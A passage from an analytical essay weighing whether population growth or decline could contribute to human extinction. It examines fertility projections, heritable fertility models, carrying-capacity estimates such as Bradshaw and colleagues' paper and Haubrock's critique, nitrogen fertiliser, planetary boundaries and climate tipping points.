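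Cribb's definition also makes his ranking hard to test. If overpopulation means too much consumption as well as too many people, a country with a shrinking population and rising consumption can become more overpopulated. The definition may fairly describe the pressure on nature, but it doesn't show how much of the danger would disappear if there were fewer people.

### The critics of the classifications

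Some researchers think the standard classifications rank ecological dangers too low. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that the definition of existential risk influences which dangers researchers focus on before they look at evidence. They trace Bostrom's definition to a set of moral views that few people share, including the belief that humanity should eventually use technology to move beyond its present biological form. Under that definition, a society that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war.

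Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, applies the same objection to *The Limits to Growth*. If its model is right, continued growth could end in catastrophe. But if people heeded the warning and stayed within the Earth's limits, they might never reach technological maturity, which Bostrom's definition would also count as an existential catastrophe. Restraint would meet that definition only if it were permanent and also held back technology. A world that reduced its population to four billion and kept doing research would not be stagnating. Still, Kemp is right that the definition mixes a question about survival with one about what kind of future is worth having. Cremer and Kemp would study the two questions separately, and most of the argument about overpopulation and extinction doesn't require an answer to the second.

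They also criticise Ord's distinction between risks and risk factors, because they think nobody understands society or the Earth well enough to separate the two. Economists struggle to forecast output even a year ahead, and demographers keep getting population growth wrong. They argue that researchers who look for a single hazard that could kill everyone end up favouring speculative dangers, because a vivid story about a future technology is hard to rule out. Climate change, which scientists can observe, then looks less serious. They would rather ask how much a process adds to the overall chance of extinction, and by what plausible pathways.

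Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, put this approach into practice for climate change. They give four reasons to worry about the worst cases:

- Climate change played a part in the fall of many past societies and in all five of the great mass extinctions.
- It could directly set off other disasters, such as wars and epidemics.
- It could cause several smaller problems, including lost land, scarce water and economic damage, that together make many systems fail at once.
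- It could leave humanity unable to recover from some other cataclysm, such as a nuclear war.

"Climate Endgame" defines a latent risk as one that lies dormant until conditions change. The resource depletion behind Bostrom's "crunch" works the same way, because worn-out soils and exhausted mines may be manageable in peacetime but disastrous after a collapse.

Their evidence is strongest for food and heat. In the four largest maize-growing regions, the yearly chance of losing more than 10% of production rises from 7% at 2°C of warming to 86% at 4°C. About 30 million people now live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C, mainly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast. Under a medium-high scenario for both emissions and population growth, that number would reach around 2 billion by 2070. Population pressure matters here as exposure, because slower growth in the hottest countries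 would leave fewer people in danger at the same level of warming.

Kemp and colleagues distinguish catastrophe from extinction. They define global catastrophic risk as the chance that a quarter of the world's people die within years or decades and that critical systems such as food are severely disrupted. Today that would mean about 2.1 billion deaths and 6.2 billion survivors. They use "extinction threat" for any plausible and significant contributor to the total risk of extinction, and they admit that words like "plausible" are necessarily vague.

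### The demand for a mechanism

The usual reply to these critics is that nobody can rank a stressor without saying what it does. Almost everything, including schools, inequality and trust in government, affects humanity's ability to cope with disasters. In his interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord worries that people who accept the idea of a risk factor will use it to justify whatever they already wanted to work on. Population is especially easy to use this way because it affects food, water, energy, migration and war.

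Ord also doubts that combined disasters add as much risk as people imagine. If two disasters are independent and each has a 1 in 100 chance, the chance of both is only 1 in 10,000. For the combination to matter, one must make the other much more likely. He says he has struggled to find numbers that produce a large effect, and would like others to make the most alarming case they can.

Kemp imagines how such a case might go. By 2075 the world has warmed by 4°C, and NATO begins spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. International tension grows, and nuclear war breaks out. The war stops the spraying, so decades of suppressed warming arrive almost at once. New diseases spread, along with an altered smallpox virus from an evacuated laboratory. The survivors can't rebuild the technology they need, and the last of them dies near Dunedin, New Zealand.

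Kemp's scenario has about seven steps. If each had an even chance and they were all independent, the whole sequence would have a probability of 1 in 128. If the first step still had an even chance, but each later step had a 90% chance once the previous one had happened, the probability would be more than 1 in 4. These numbers are also invented, but they show that Kemp and Ord disagree mainly about how strongly one disaster leads to the next. Kemp calls the scenario speculative, and population growth plays no part in it. The extra warming comes from a climate more sensitive than expected and from computing that uses a lot of energy.

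Kemp also concedes that scientists who call extreme warming catastrophic have not spelled out how it would lead to mass death. He answers that the causes of past collapses were always tangled, citing Caracol, a Maya city that came through one drought with little trouble but broke down during another of similar severity, after war and inequality had weakened it. This is a good reason to study combinations of causes, but researchers still need to identify a mechanism, and answering Cremer and Kemp's own question about pathways requires one.

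Unless researchers specify a mechanism, the invented figures allow the contribution of population pressure to be negligible or to exceed the direct risk of nuclear war. Ranking population first is therefore no better supported than leaving it out. To make a useful estimate, researchers would have to specify which danger a larger population makes worse, by how much, and compared with what smaller population.

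Population growth could contribute to extinction through a war over water. India and Pakistan share rivers, have growing populations and own nuclear weapons. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a nuclear war between them could kill more than two billion people, mostly through famine after smoke blocked the sunlight, and that one between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion. Other modellers, led by Jon Reisner, expect less smoke and a milder effect. To estimate how much population growth adds to the risk, researchers would need to know how much water shortages raise the chance of such a war. Kemp reports evidence that climate change can trigger or worsen conflict where government is weak or ethnic groups are divided, but this is far from enough to estimate the probability of nuclear war. Even five billion deaths would leave about three billion people alive,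 so extinction would require a further cause that could kill the survivors.

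## Whether birth rates will stay low

Population growth is dangerous only if it continues, unless humanity has already exceeded what the Earth can support, as Rees and Cribb believe. Most demographers expect growth to stop within about sixty years, though they disagree about how soon. Some researchers who study evolution and culture think it would later resume. Others fear that birth rates will stay so low that the population shrinks for centuries.

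### What the projections assume

The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the chance that world population will peak this century at 80%, up from an estimate of about 30% a decade earlier. In 2019, according to Our World in Data, the UN still expected the population to reach 10.9 billion in 2100 and keep growing after that. The UN usually revises its projections every two years, but in late October 2026 the Population Division's website still listed the 2024 edition as the latest.

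The change came mainly from births falling faster than expected, especially in China. The United Nations (2024) reports that women have fewer than 2.1 children on average in more than half of all countries, and fewer than 1.4 in nearly a fifth. But it expects the combined population of nine countries, including Angola, Niger and Somalia, to double between 2024 and 2054.

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) and the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) publish rival projections. IIASA's latest figures appear in FOX Weather's *World's population forecast to peak in 2080 before declining, new projections show*. Two newer estimates are much lower. In *Terra Incognita* (2026), the economists Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick argue that humanity is probably already below replacement fertility. Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, suggests in *Falling fertility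 rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026) that the population could peak even sooner than they expect.

| Projection | Peak population | Year of peak | Population in 2100 | Children per woman in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN | 10.3 billion | 2084 | 10.2 billion | 1.8 |
| IIASA | 10.13 billion | 2080 | 9.88 billion | about 1.7 |
| IHME | 9.73 billion | 2064 | 8.79 billion | 1.66 |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick | about 9 billion | about 2056 | – | – |
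| Wood Mackenzie | 8.9 billion | 2053 | – | – |

IHME has since lowered its forecast for fertility in 2100 to 1.59 children per woman. Bradshaw and colleagues, however, recently estimated that the population will peak at a higher level than the UN expects.

The usual replacement rate of 2.1 children per woman applies where few children die. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick put the rate for the whole world at about 2.2, which is roughly the present fertility rate. Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* that they also found about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected in 37 countries with recent data, a shortfall of 9.3%. But those countries account for only about an eighth of the world's births, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere.

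Researchers also disagree about whether fertility will recover in countries where it is already very low. IIASA's researchers assume that every country will slowly approach 1.75 children per woman by 2200, as KC, Dhakad and colleagues (2024) explain in *Updating the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) Global Population and Human Capital Projections*. Fertility would therefore have to rise in countries where it is 1.6 or below. In AEI's *The global fertility crisis is worse than you think*, Fernández-Villaverde says that such a rebound "does not make a lot of sense". He and Norrick expect a fertility rate near 1 in East Asia, about 1.2 in Latin America and perhaps 1.5 in northern Europe.

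Forecasters have also underestimated fertility. KC and colleagues compared the fertility rates that IIASA projected in 2013 with the UN's estimates for 2015 to 2020. Fertility had fallen less than expected in most countries, particularly in sub-Saharan Africa and Central Asia, but more than expected in some others, including South Korea.

Total population is easier to forecast than fertility, because most of the parents of the next few decades are already alive. In 1990 the UN projected 8.5 billion people for 2025, which was less than 4% too high. Projections for 2100 have more room for error. Mullan and Haqq-Misra cite one in which an extra half a child per woman produces almost 17 billion people by then. If fertility had stayed at its mid-2010s rates, the total in 2100 would be about 25 billion. Growth would speed up in that case even if no country's birth rate rose, because the countries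 with the largest families would make up a growing share of the world's population.

### If family size is inherited

The same arithmetic applies to groups within a country. People from large families tend to have somewhat more children themselves, whether because of genes, religion or upbringing. If this tendency is strong enough, low fertility can't last, because people who want few children will make up a shrinking share of each generation.

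Suppose that 1% of today's population belongs to a group that grows by 2% a year, while everyone else declines by 0.5% a year. With thirty-year generations, this means about 3.7 children per woman in the group and 1.8 outside it. The ratio between the two starts at 1 to 99 and rises by a factor of 1.02/0.995 each year. They are equal in size after

ln 99 / ln(1.02/0.995) ≈ 185 years.

| Years from now | Fast-growing group | Everyone else | Total | Group's share |
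|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 billion | 8.2 billion | 8.3 billion | 1% |
| 100 | 0.6 billion | 5.0 billion | 5.6 billion | 11% |
| 150 | 1.6 billion | 3.9 billion | 5.5 billion | 29% |
| 185 | 3.2 billion | 3.3 billion | 6.5 billion | 50% |
| 250 | 11.7 billion | 2.3 billion | 14.1 billion | 83% |
| 300 | 31.6 billion | 1.8 billion | 33.4 billion | 95% |

The population would fall for about 130 years before rising again, so a long decline would not prove that growth had ended permanently. After about 260 years, the population would pass 17 billion, the number of people Mullan and Haqq-Misra think present farmland could feed.

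UN demographers assume that fertility in countries that have completed the demographic transition settles towards a long-run average. In *The Heritability of Fertility Makes World Population Stabilization Unlikely in the Foreseeable Future* (2019), Jason Collins and Lionel Page replaced this assumption with a model in which children partly inherit their parents' tendency to have more or fewer children. In their model, fertility rises over time because children from large families make up a growing share of each generation, and the world's population ends up larger than the UN projects.

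Martin Kolk and colleagues modelled low fertility in *Correlations in Fertility Across Generations* (2014) as part of new lifestyles that people pick up partly from their parents and partly from everyone else. In their model, if only one such lifestyle spreads, the families that resist it eventually multiply and fertility recovers. If new lifestyles keep arriving faster than large families can spread, the descendants of people who resisted one can adopt the next, and fertility may stay low.

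Arenberg and colleagues (2022) replied in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* that inheritance of high fertility does not guarantee population growth. Some children of large families choose to have small ones, and fertility is falling even in groups where it is high.

The worked example assumes that nobody ever leaves the group, so the first objection changes the result considerably. If a third of each generation leaves and has children at the ordinary rate, the group's share of the population levels off at about 36%, and it never becomes a majority. The group still grows by about 0.6% a year, and eventually the whole population does too. If more than about 45% of each generation leaves, the group shrinks along with everyone else.

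Measurements suggest that fertility is only weakly inherited. *With a Whimper* (Geruso and Spears, 2023) cites the economist Tom Vogl's finding that where fertility is below three, differences between families raise the next generation's rate by only about 4%, which would lift a rate of 1.7 to less than 1.8. Geruso and Spears, who also worked on the reply by Arenberg and colleagues, divided India's population into 16 groups by education, region and religion, and found that the number of children women had by age 30 was falling in all of them.

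The Hutterites were once among the fastest-growing groups on record, but their birth rate has also fallen, by about half. The Amish are a harder case for the critics, because about 400,000 of them live in North America, their population doubles roughly every twenty years, and most of their children stay. Geruso and Spears doubt that a small, close-knit community could keep its discipline, or find enough land to live as it does now, if it grew to hundreds of millions. This doubt is reasonable, but nobody has been able to test it.

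Simulations published by Warren in 2015 suggest that even if a small group kept its high fertility, it would need about seven centuries to have a major effect on the world's population. The worked example is much faster because the group starts with 83 million people and keeps all of them. Heritable fertility therefore offers little reason to expect rapid growth in the next hundred years. Over several centuries, it could bring back the danger from population growth, since a growing population would face the same limits on food and land as any other.

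### If birth rates never recover

Dean Spears and Michael Geruso, economists at the University of Texas at Austin, argue in *After the Spike* (2025) that the population will not fall to some comfortable number and stay there. According to the blog The Dangerous Economist (2025), they warn that a long enough period of low births could bring human extinction closer.

*The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) relies mainly on the number of children women have over their whole lives. The total fertility rate describes a single year, so it dips when women postpone having children and may recover later. The paper finds that where the lifetime number has fallen low, it has not rebounded. An earlier paper by Geruso and Spears counts 27 countries with good records in which this number has dropped below 1.9 for women born since 1950. It has not risen above two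 again in any of them.

Those 27 cases cover only a few decades, and many of the countries influence one another. Starting with women born in 1950 also leaves out the baby boom. In England and Wales, women born around 1907 had fewer than two children on average, but those born in the mid-1930s had about 2.4. So fertility can recover, although this recovery lasted only about a generation.

Governments have had little success in raising fertility. Aris reports that Singapore's fertility rate fell from 1.24 to 0.87 in a decade despite generous payments to parents. Geruso and Spears find that such policies can greatly change the number of births in a given year without much changing how many children women eventually have.

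Geruso and Spears also reject the idea that fertility will naturally settle at the replacement rate. Nobody chooses the average for a whole population, even though each couple can choose to have two children. Hunger and disease can shrink a population that is too large, but demographers know of no comparable force that raises births when a population is shrinking. The statisticians Adrian Raftery and Hana Ševčíková estimate a 90% chance that world fertility stays below replacement until 2300.

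Geruso and Spears estimated how fast the population could fall by following the UN's central projection to 2100 and then moving every country to the same low birth rate over a few decades. The world now has more than 130 million births a year. The last column of the table is a separate calculation that assumes generations of 32 years.

| Long-run children per woman | Place with about this rate in 2023 | Births fall below 20 million a year | Births fall below 10 million a year | Years for each further tenfold fall |
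|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | South America | 2495 | 2660 | 550 |
| 1.66 | United States | 2345 | 2445 | 340 |
| 1.5 | Europe | 2275 | 2345 | 230 |
| 1.2 | East Asia | 2240 | 2280 | 140 |
| 1.0 | – | 2235 | 2270 | 100 |

At the American rate, fewer than 30 billion people would be born in the future, compared with about 120 billion in the past. That would drastically shorten human history, but the decline would be slow. With ten million births a year, there would still be more than a billion people, because most of those born would live past eighty. The population would then have to fall tenfold about five more times to reach 10,000, Dougan's threshold for extinction. It would reach that level after the year 4100 at 1.66 children per woman, or around 2800 at 1.0.

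Dougan extends the decline in the same way and gets a date of about 3000 for a long-run rate of 1.35. In his extreme case of 0.6, below even South Korea's present rate of about 0.8, the population reaches 10,000 in 2434. All these dates assume that nothing changes people's behaviour for centuries, and Geruso and Spears say there is "something silly" about following such a projection to the end. They worry more that a much smaller population might not sustain a complex economy and could die out in a disaster that a larger one would survive.

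Population decline might also cause birth rates to rise again. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick suspect that modern life keeps families small by making a third child expensive and making it easier to have none. If they are right, a population too small to maintain modern schools, careers and contraception could lose the conditions that hold births down. Dougan considers a version of this in which worsening conditions lead people to have more children and the population grows again. He calls it possible but finds no evidence for it. None would be expected yet, because no modern country has shrunk enough to lose its technology.

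A population with too few births can shrink towards extinction while everyone lives a long life and has more land and water than before. It can also stop shrinking at any time before the last few generations if people decide to have more children. Overgrowth, by contrast, would kill people through shortage or lasting damage to the land and climate, and the harm could continue after births had fallen. Marois and Lutz (2026) argue in *Low fertility may persist and could be good for the economy* that even lasting low fertility need not harm the economy.

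Low birth rates would do little to reduce the population this century, because today's children have yet to become parents. In the UN, IIASA and IHME projections, the population in 2100 is larger than today's 8.3 billion. If Rees and Cribb are right that eight billion is already too many, humanity will remain in overshoot for at least three more generations unless it uses far fewer resources or the Earth can support more people.

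## How many people the Earth can support, and what could lower the number

Rees and Cribb are right that eight billion people are too many only if the Earth's carrying capacity is lower than that. Scientists have been estimating this number for more than three centuries. In 1995 Joel Cohen, the mathematical biologist who later criticised the doomsday equation, published a survey of 66 estimates. In *Can Earth support 4 billion people sustainably and well?*, Cohen (2024) reports that those from the second half of the twentieth century ranged from less than 1 billion people to more than 1,000 billion. He left one estimate off his chart because it was at least 10¹⁶, more than a million times today's population. Half of the estimates fell between 4 billion and 16 billion. The estimates have spread further apart over time, unlike repeated measurements of a physical constant, which usually converge.

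### Why the estimates differ

Antoni van Leeuwenhoek, the Dutch pioneer of the microscope, made the earliest estimate in 1679. He reckoned that Holland had about a million inhabitants and that the world's inhabited land was 13,385 times as large. If all of it were as crowded as Holland, it would hold 13.4 billion people. This assumes that the rest of the world could feed as many people per square mile as Holland did, but Holland was importing grain from the Baltic.

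Many later authors divided the largest possible harvest by the least food a person needs. The answer depends heavily on diet, and how people use their grain can change it by a factor of more than two. According to Cohen (2017), *How many people can the Earth support?*, farmers were growing about 2.5 billion tonnes of cereals a year. A tonne contains roughly 3.5 million kilocalories and a person needs about 2,250 a day, so the harvest held enough energy for 10.7 billion people. But people ate only 43% of it, enough for 4.6 billion. Farmers fed 36% to animals, and the remaining 21% went mainly to industry.

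Assumptions about technology matter even more. In 2004 Jeroen van den Bergh and Piet Rietveld reviewed 94 estimates from 51 studies. The lowest was 650 million, for a world with poor technology and too little water, and the highest was 288 billion, for one in which every country used the best technology imaginable. The median was 7.7 billion, close to the present population. Because the estimates rest on such different assumptions, the median is of little use for judging how many people the Earth could support under any one set of them.

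People also disagree about what counts as an acceptable life. *We know how many people the earth can support* (Tucker 2020) gives an optimistic limit of 3 billion for people living in modern industrial societies. Cohen lists eleven questions that an estimate must answer, including how much inequality people will accept, how much risk they will run and how far ahead they are looking. If the Earth could support 8 billion people now but only 1 billion in an ice age, the number it could support indefinitely would be 1 billion, even though the next ice age may be tens of thousands of years away.

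Cohen concludes that the idea of a human carrying capacity has "questionable scientific content", but he does not rule out a limit. Rockefeller University's *How Many People Can The Earth Support?* quotes him as saying that conventional farming could never feed 694 billion people, because too little rain falls. The limit exists, but human choices change it so much that no single figure can show whether humanity has passed it.

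### A limit read from the growth rate

Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues (2026), in *Earth has surpassed its sustainable human carrying capacity*, tried to avoid assumptions about food and technology by using population records alone. They calculated the population's growth rate for every year from 1800 to 2023 and plotted it against the number of people alive. They then fitted a separate straight line to each period in which the relationship looked different.

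| Period | Change in yearly growth rate for each extra billion people | Share of variation the line explains |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1949 | Up by 0.33 to 0.46 percentage points | 49% |
| 1950–1961 | No clear relationship | – |
| 1962–2023 | Down by 0.23 to 0.25 percentage points | 95% |

In the first period, larger populations grew faster, as von Foerster and Kremer had also found. The growth rate peaked in 1962–63 and has fallen since. With N in billions, the line for the last period is roughly

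r = 0.0285 − 0.0024N.

This is the logistic equation in another form. Growth reaches zero when N is 0.0285/0.0024, or about 11.9 billion. Allowing for uncertainty in the fit, Bradshaw and colleagues give a maximum of 11.7 to 12.4 billion.

They expect the population to reach this maximum between 2067 and 2076, but their line does not support those dates. A population that follows the line grows logistically, so it approaches the maximum without ever reaching it. Starting from 8.1 billion in 2023, the line gives about 10.7 billion in the early 2070s, with the population still growing by some 30 million a year. To reach 12 billion by then, the world would have to keep adding about 80 million people a year, with growth hardly slowing.

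The "sustainable" figure of 2.5 billion, which Cribb relies on, comes from the earlier period. Bradshaw and colleagues found that population growth before 1950 peaked at 1.1% in 1929–30, and they calculated a population of 2.47 billion from that peak. Most estimates put the world's population in 1930 at about 2.1 billion, so their figure fits 1950 better than 1930. It also isn't obvious why a population should be sustainable at the size at which it grew fastest, and people in 1930 were already burning coal and oil. Using the highest growth rate in the whole record would have given a benchmark of about 3.2 billion, the population in 1963.

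Bradshaw and colleagues support their figure with a second calculation, based on the ecological footprint. If 8 billion people use 1.7 times what the Earth can renew, a target of using half of what it can renew allows 8 × 0.5/1.7, or 2.35 billion people. A target of using all of it would allow 4.7 billion. Technology matters as much as the target, because about 60% of the footprint is the forest that would be needed to absorb carbon dioxide emissions. Without those emissions, today's population would use about 0.7 of what the Earth can renew, and even the lower target would allow almost 6 billion people.

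### Haubrock's objections

The biologist Phillip Haubrock criticised the paper in the same journal. Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues answered him in July 2026 in *Reply to comment on 'Global human population has surpassed Earth's sustainable carrying capacity'*, which sorts his criticisms into seven points. The most important is his argument that population growth slowed because of the demographic transition, so the slowdown is not a sign that humanity has met an ecological limit.

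Bradshaw and colleagues reply that the demographic transition describes what happened without explaining it. Births in the Indian state of Kerala fell to about 1.8 per woman by 1991 although incomes were modest, while women in wealthy Saudi Arabia had an average of 5.8 children between 1980 and 2000. They also argue that crowding can reduce births indirectly, through the cost of raising children or the fear of conflict, long before anyone starves.

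Such indirect effects are possible, but Kerala is a poor example. The reply itself attributes Kerala's small families to schooling, public health services and women's greater power, none of which is a shortage. The 2026 paper by Bradshaw and colleagues also found that life expectancy rose throughout the period of slowing growth. If anything that lowers the birth rate counts as a response to crowding, a falling growth rate doesn't show whether people have run out of resources or want fewer children.

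The regional results add to this doubt. In Oceania, where Australia and New Zealand dominate the data, growth slowed more steeply with rising population than in any other region. Extending the line there gives a maximum of 20 to 110 million people. Australia is one of the most sparsely populated countries in the world and exports most of its wheat, so this maximum is hardly a measure of how many people the land could feed.

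Haubrock also objects that two quantities can rise together for decades without one causing the other. Bradshaw and colleagues had reported that population since 1962 predicts global temperature, emissions and the ecological footprint better than energy use per person does. They accept the warning and say they offered these correlations as supporting evidence, not proof of cause. They add that their main result is safer because growth rates usually have less of a long-term trend than totals do. That defence is weak here, since the growth rate fell from over 2% to below 1% in the period they studied, while population rose fairly steadily by roughly 80 million a year. A plot of growth rate against population is therefore nearly a plot of growth rate against time, and it would slope downwards whatever had made growth slow.

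Haubrock's third main point is that the benchmark of 2.5 billion depends on value judgments. The authors agree that any estimate of "sustainable" capacity does, but answer that the exact target hardly matters, because with a target of 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7 of an Earth there are still 2.4 to 3.4 times as many people as the target allows. This only shows that the conclusion holds under small changes to the target if diets and energy sources stay as they are.

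Population growth has slowed since 1962, and a maximum of about 12 billion is a reasonable extrapolation if the trend continues, though the UN expects a lower peak. The figure of 2.5 billion is not a valid estimate of how many people the Earth can support. Bradshaw and colleagues say in their reply that they do not infer from slowing growth that humanity has exceeded its carrying capacity. The press release for the original paper, Flinders University's *Global human population pushing Earth past breaking point*, reports Bradshaw as saying almost the opposite, that the trend is a clear biological signal of living beyond the Earth's means. It also says that the study does not predict sudden collapse. An argument that humanity is in overshoot needs direct evidence of depletion, because slowing growth does not establish it.

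### What nitrogen fertiliser did to the limit

New technology can raise harvests permanently, as better seed does, or only until a resource runs out, as in Punjab, where pumps draw groundwater for irrigation faster than it is replenished. Nitrogen fertiliser, which helps feed billions of people, relies on both a practically unlimited resource and finite ones. Factories make it with nitrogen from the air, but most also need natural gas or coal.

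Plants need nitrogen to make protein. Air is 78% nitrogen, but its atoms come in tightly bound pairs that crops cannot use. In 1908 the German chemist Fritz Haber found a way to combine it with hydrogen to make ammonia,

N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃,

and Carl Bosch turned this into an industrial process. Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* (2017) explains why older methods could not have done the same. Manure returns nitrogen to the fields but adds none. Peas and beans do add it, but in western Europe in the late nineteenth century they yielded less than half as much as cereals.

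Synthetic nitrogen fertilizer fed nobody in 1900, 44% of humanity in 2000 and 48% in 2008, according to estimates compiled by Our World in Data. Without it, not all of those people would starve, because people could eat some of the grain they now feed to animals. But no other source of nitrogen could support today's population on today's diet.

The nitrogen itself will not run out, since bacteria return it to the air, but the natural gas that factories use to make the fertiliser could run out. Future Farming, a trade publication, puts ammonia's share of the world's natural gas production at 3 to 5%. Proven gas reserves would last about fifty years at present rates of use, but around a thousand if people used them only to make ammonia. Making all the world's ammonia with hydrogen from water would take about 6% of the electricity the world now generates.

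Phosphorus is harder to supply than nitrogen. Crops need both, but companies have to mine phosphate rock and treat it with sulphuric acid. Most of the sulphur for that acid is a by-product of refining oil and gas, so a world that gave up fossil fuels would need another source of sulphur. Farmers can recycle phosphorus from manure and sewage, which would make the mined supply last longer but not replace it.

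A sudden interruption to fertiliser supplies is more dangerous than a slow depletion. After the blockade of the Strait of Hormuz began in February 2026, the price of urea, the most common nitrogen fertiliser, rose to its highest level since 2022, according to the World Bank's *Fertilizer prices surge as Strait of Hormuz disruptions tighten supplies*. In September, the International Food Policy Research Institute's *How are fertilizer markets coping with the continued closure of the Strait of Hormuz?* (2026) reported that nitrogen prices were returning to their pre-war levels, but that phosphate was still expensive because sulphur was short. In October, *Failure to activate Hormuz fertilizer plan could trigger food crisis* (Wongcha-um and Ghoshal, 2026) quoted the overseer of a UN-backed scheme, who warned that parts of Asia and Africa could face a food crisis unless the United States and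 Iran agreed within weeks to let fertiliser through. A blockade doesn't change how many people the Earth can support in the long run, but people can go hungry after one bad harvest, long before new fertiliser factories open elsewhere.

### Planetary boundaries

Fertiliser also does damage beyond the field. Rain washes the surplus into rivers and seas, where it feeds algae whose decay uses up the oxygen. This is why nitrogen and phosphorus together form one of the nine planetary boundaries that a group led by the Swedish scientist Johan Rockström proposed in 2009. The others cover climate, living nature, land use, fresh water, ocean acidity, the ozone layer, particles in the air and synthetic substances such as plastics. In September 2025, scientists at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research reported that humanity had crossed a seventh boundary, ocean acidity. Only the ozone layer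 and particles in the air remained within their limits.

Rockström and his colleagues set each planetary boundary at the cautious end of a zone of uncertainty, so crossing one does not mean that collapse has begun. Atmospheric carbon dioxide passed its boundary of 350 parts per million in the late 1980s. Several boundaries, including those for land and fresh water, do not mark any known global threshold. They are better evidence of rising risk than of how many people the Earth can support.

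In 2020, Dieter Gerten and colleagues at the Potsdam Institute nevertheless used four of the planetary boundaries, those for land, water, nitrogen and biodiversity, to estimate how many people farming could feed. If farmers kept strictly within these limits but otherwise farmed as they do now, they could feed 3.4 billion. If they also moved crops to better places and used water and fertiliser more carefully, and if people wasted less food and ate less meat, they could feed 10.2 billion within the same limits. The lower figure supports Rees and Cribb's view of present farming. The higher one almost matches the UN's expected peak, so humanity could in principle end this part of its overshoot without a smaller population.

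### People or consumption

How much population growth contributes to these pressures depends on the period. The table extends Cafaro's comparison to a longer period and to fertiliser. It shows population's share, calculated on a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplication into addition.

| Pressure | Growth in total | Growth in population | Growth per person | Population's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
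| Fossil carbon dioxide, 1970–2020 | 2.3 times | 2.1 times | 1.1 times | 89% |
| Fossil carbon dioxide, 1900–2020 | 18 times | 4.7 times | 3.8 times | 54% |
| Nitrogen fertiliser, 1961–2021 | 10 times | 2.6 times | 3.8 times | 41% |

Measuring from 1970 makes population growth look responsible for nearly all the growth in emissions, because emissions per person had already risen steeply by then. Even the lower estimates of population's share are probably too high, because consumption is so unequal. According to Oxfam figures cited by Kemp, the richest 10% of people produced 52% of carbon emissions between 1990 and 2015, and the richest 1% produced 15%, more than twice as much as the poorest half of humanity. On average, a person in the richest 1% therefore emitted over a hundred times as much as a person in the poorest half, where most population growth takes place.

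Bradshaw and colleagues cite many studies which find that emissions rise almost in proportion to population when income and other conditions stay the same. This is compatible with Oxfam's figures. Doubling a country's population would roughly double its emissions, but doubling Niger's would add far less to the world's total than doubling Germany's. If people in poor countries become rich before energy becomes clean, their numbers will affect emissions much more than they do now.

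Population affects the other planetary boundaries to different degrees. Food production drives the loss of land and wildlife, so the number of people matters, but so does their diet, because people use most farmland to raise animals. Damage to the ozone layer hardly depends on population. Since governments agreed in 1987 to protect the layer, the population has grown by almost two thirds, while production of the chemicals that damage it has fallen by about 99%.

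### Damage by a fraction and damage to zero

The estimates so far allow only for gradual change, but some natural systems have tipping points, thresholds beyond which they shift to another state and do not return when the pressure eases. Kemp reports an assessment of 16 such systems in the climate, six of which are likely to tip at 1.5 to 2°C of warming. In October 2025, researchers led by the climate scientist Tim Lenton at the University of Exeter concluded that warm-water coral reefs have already passed their threshold, which they estimate at about 1.2°C. The world has warmed by about 1.4°C.

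An irreversible shift can still leave most of the Earth's capacity to support people intact. The risk of extinction depends on how much of that capacity the shift would remove and which people would lose it.

| Shift | How long it would take | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Death of warm-water coral reefs | Decades | Less fish and more coastal flooding for hundreds of millions of people |
| Dieback of the Amazon rainforest | Decades to a century | Less rain for South American farms, and more carbon dioxide in the air |
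| Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean's main circulation | Decades to a century | With further warming, loss of about half the land suited to wheat and maize |
| Melting of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets | Centuries to millennia | A rise in sea level of about 10 metres |
| Runaway greenhouse effect | Unknown | No place left where people could live |

Only the last of these would reduce carrying capacity to zero. The others would remove a fraction of it, possibly a very large one. If a shift halved a capacity of 8.3 billion, the Earth could still support more than 4 billion people, and even after ten separate halvings it could support about 8 million. Kemp warns that one shift can set off another in a "tipping cascade", so several may occur together. That makes great losses more likely, but to reduce capacity to zero, each shift would still have to reach places that the others spared.

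Some ecologists have suggested that species loss could itself trigger a sudden worldwide collapse. Barry Brook and colleagues argued in 2013 that this is unlikely on land. Forests and grasslands on different continents respond to local pressures, and they are too weakly connected for a collapse in one to spread to the rest. Peter Kareiva and Valerie Carranza (2018) also doubted that biodiversity has a global threshold beyond which its loss would threaten humanity. They worried more about climate, fresh water and ocean acidity, because these involve self-reinforcing changes, long delays and direct effects on food. Kemp cites evidence that large ecosystems may collapse faster than expected for their size. This is a reason to worry about the Amazon, but it does not show that a collapse there would spread to forests as distant as Siberia's.

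### Why damage can arrive after the peak

Warming depends on all the carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted, so it continues even while a population shrinks. Each additional trillion tonnes causes about 0.45°C of warming. People now emit about 42 billion tonnes a year. The table shows total emissions after population peaks under three hypothetical futures, assuming this is the annual rate at the peak.

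| Population after the peak | Emissions per person | Later emissions (billion tonnes) | Further warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 1% a year | Stay the same | 4,200 | 1.9°C |
| Stays the same | Fall 3% a year | 1,400 | 0.6°C |
| Falls 1% a year | Fall 3% a year | 1,050 | 0.5°C |

Population decline alone would not prevent most future warming, and it would add only a small benefit to a steady shift to clean energy. Kuruc (2026) argues more generally in *The Environmental Benefits of Low Fertility and Population Decline are Overstated* that a shrinking population would help the environment far less than people believe.

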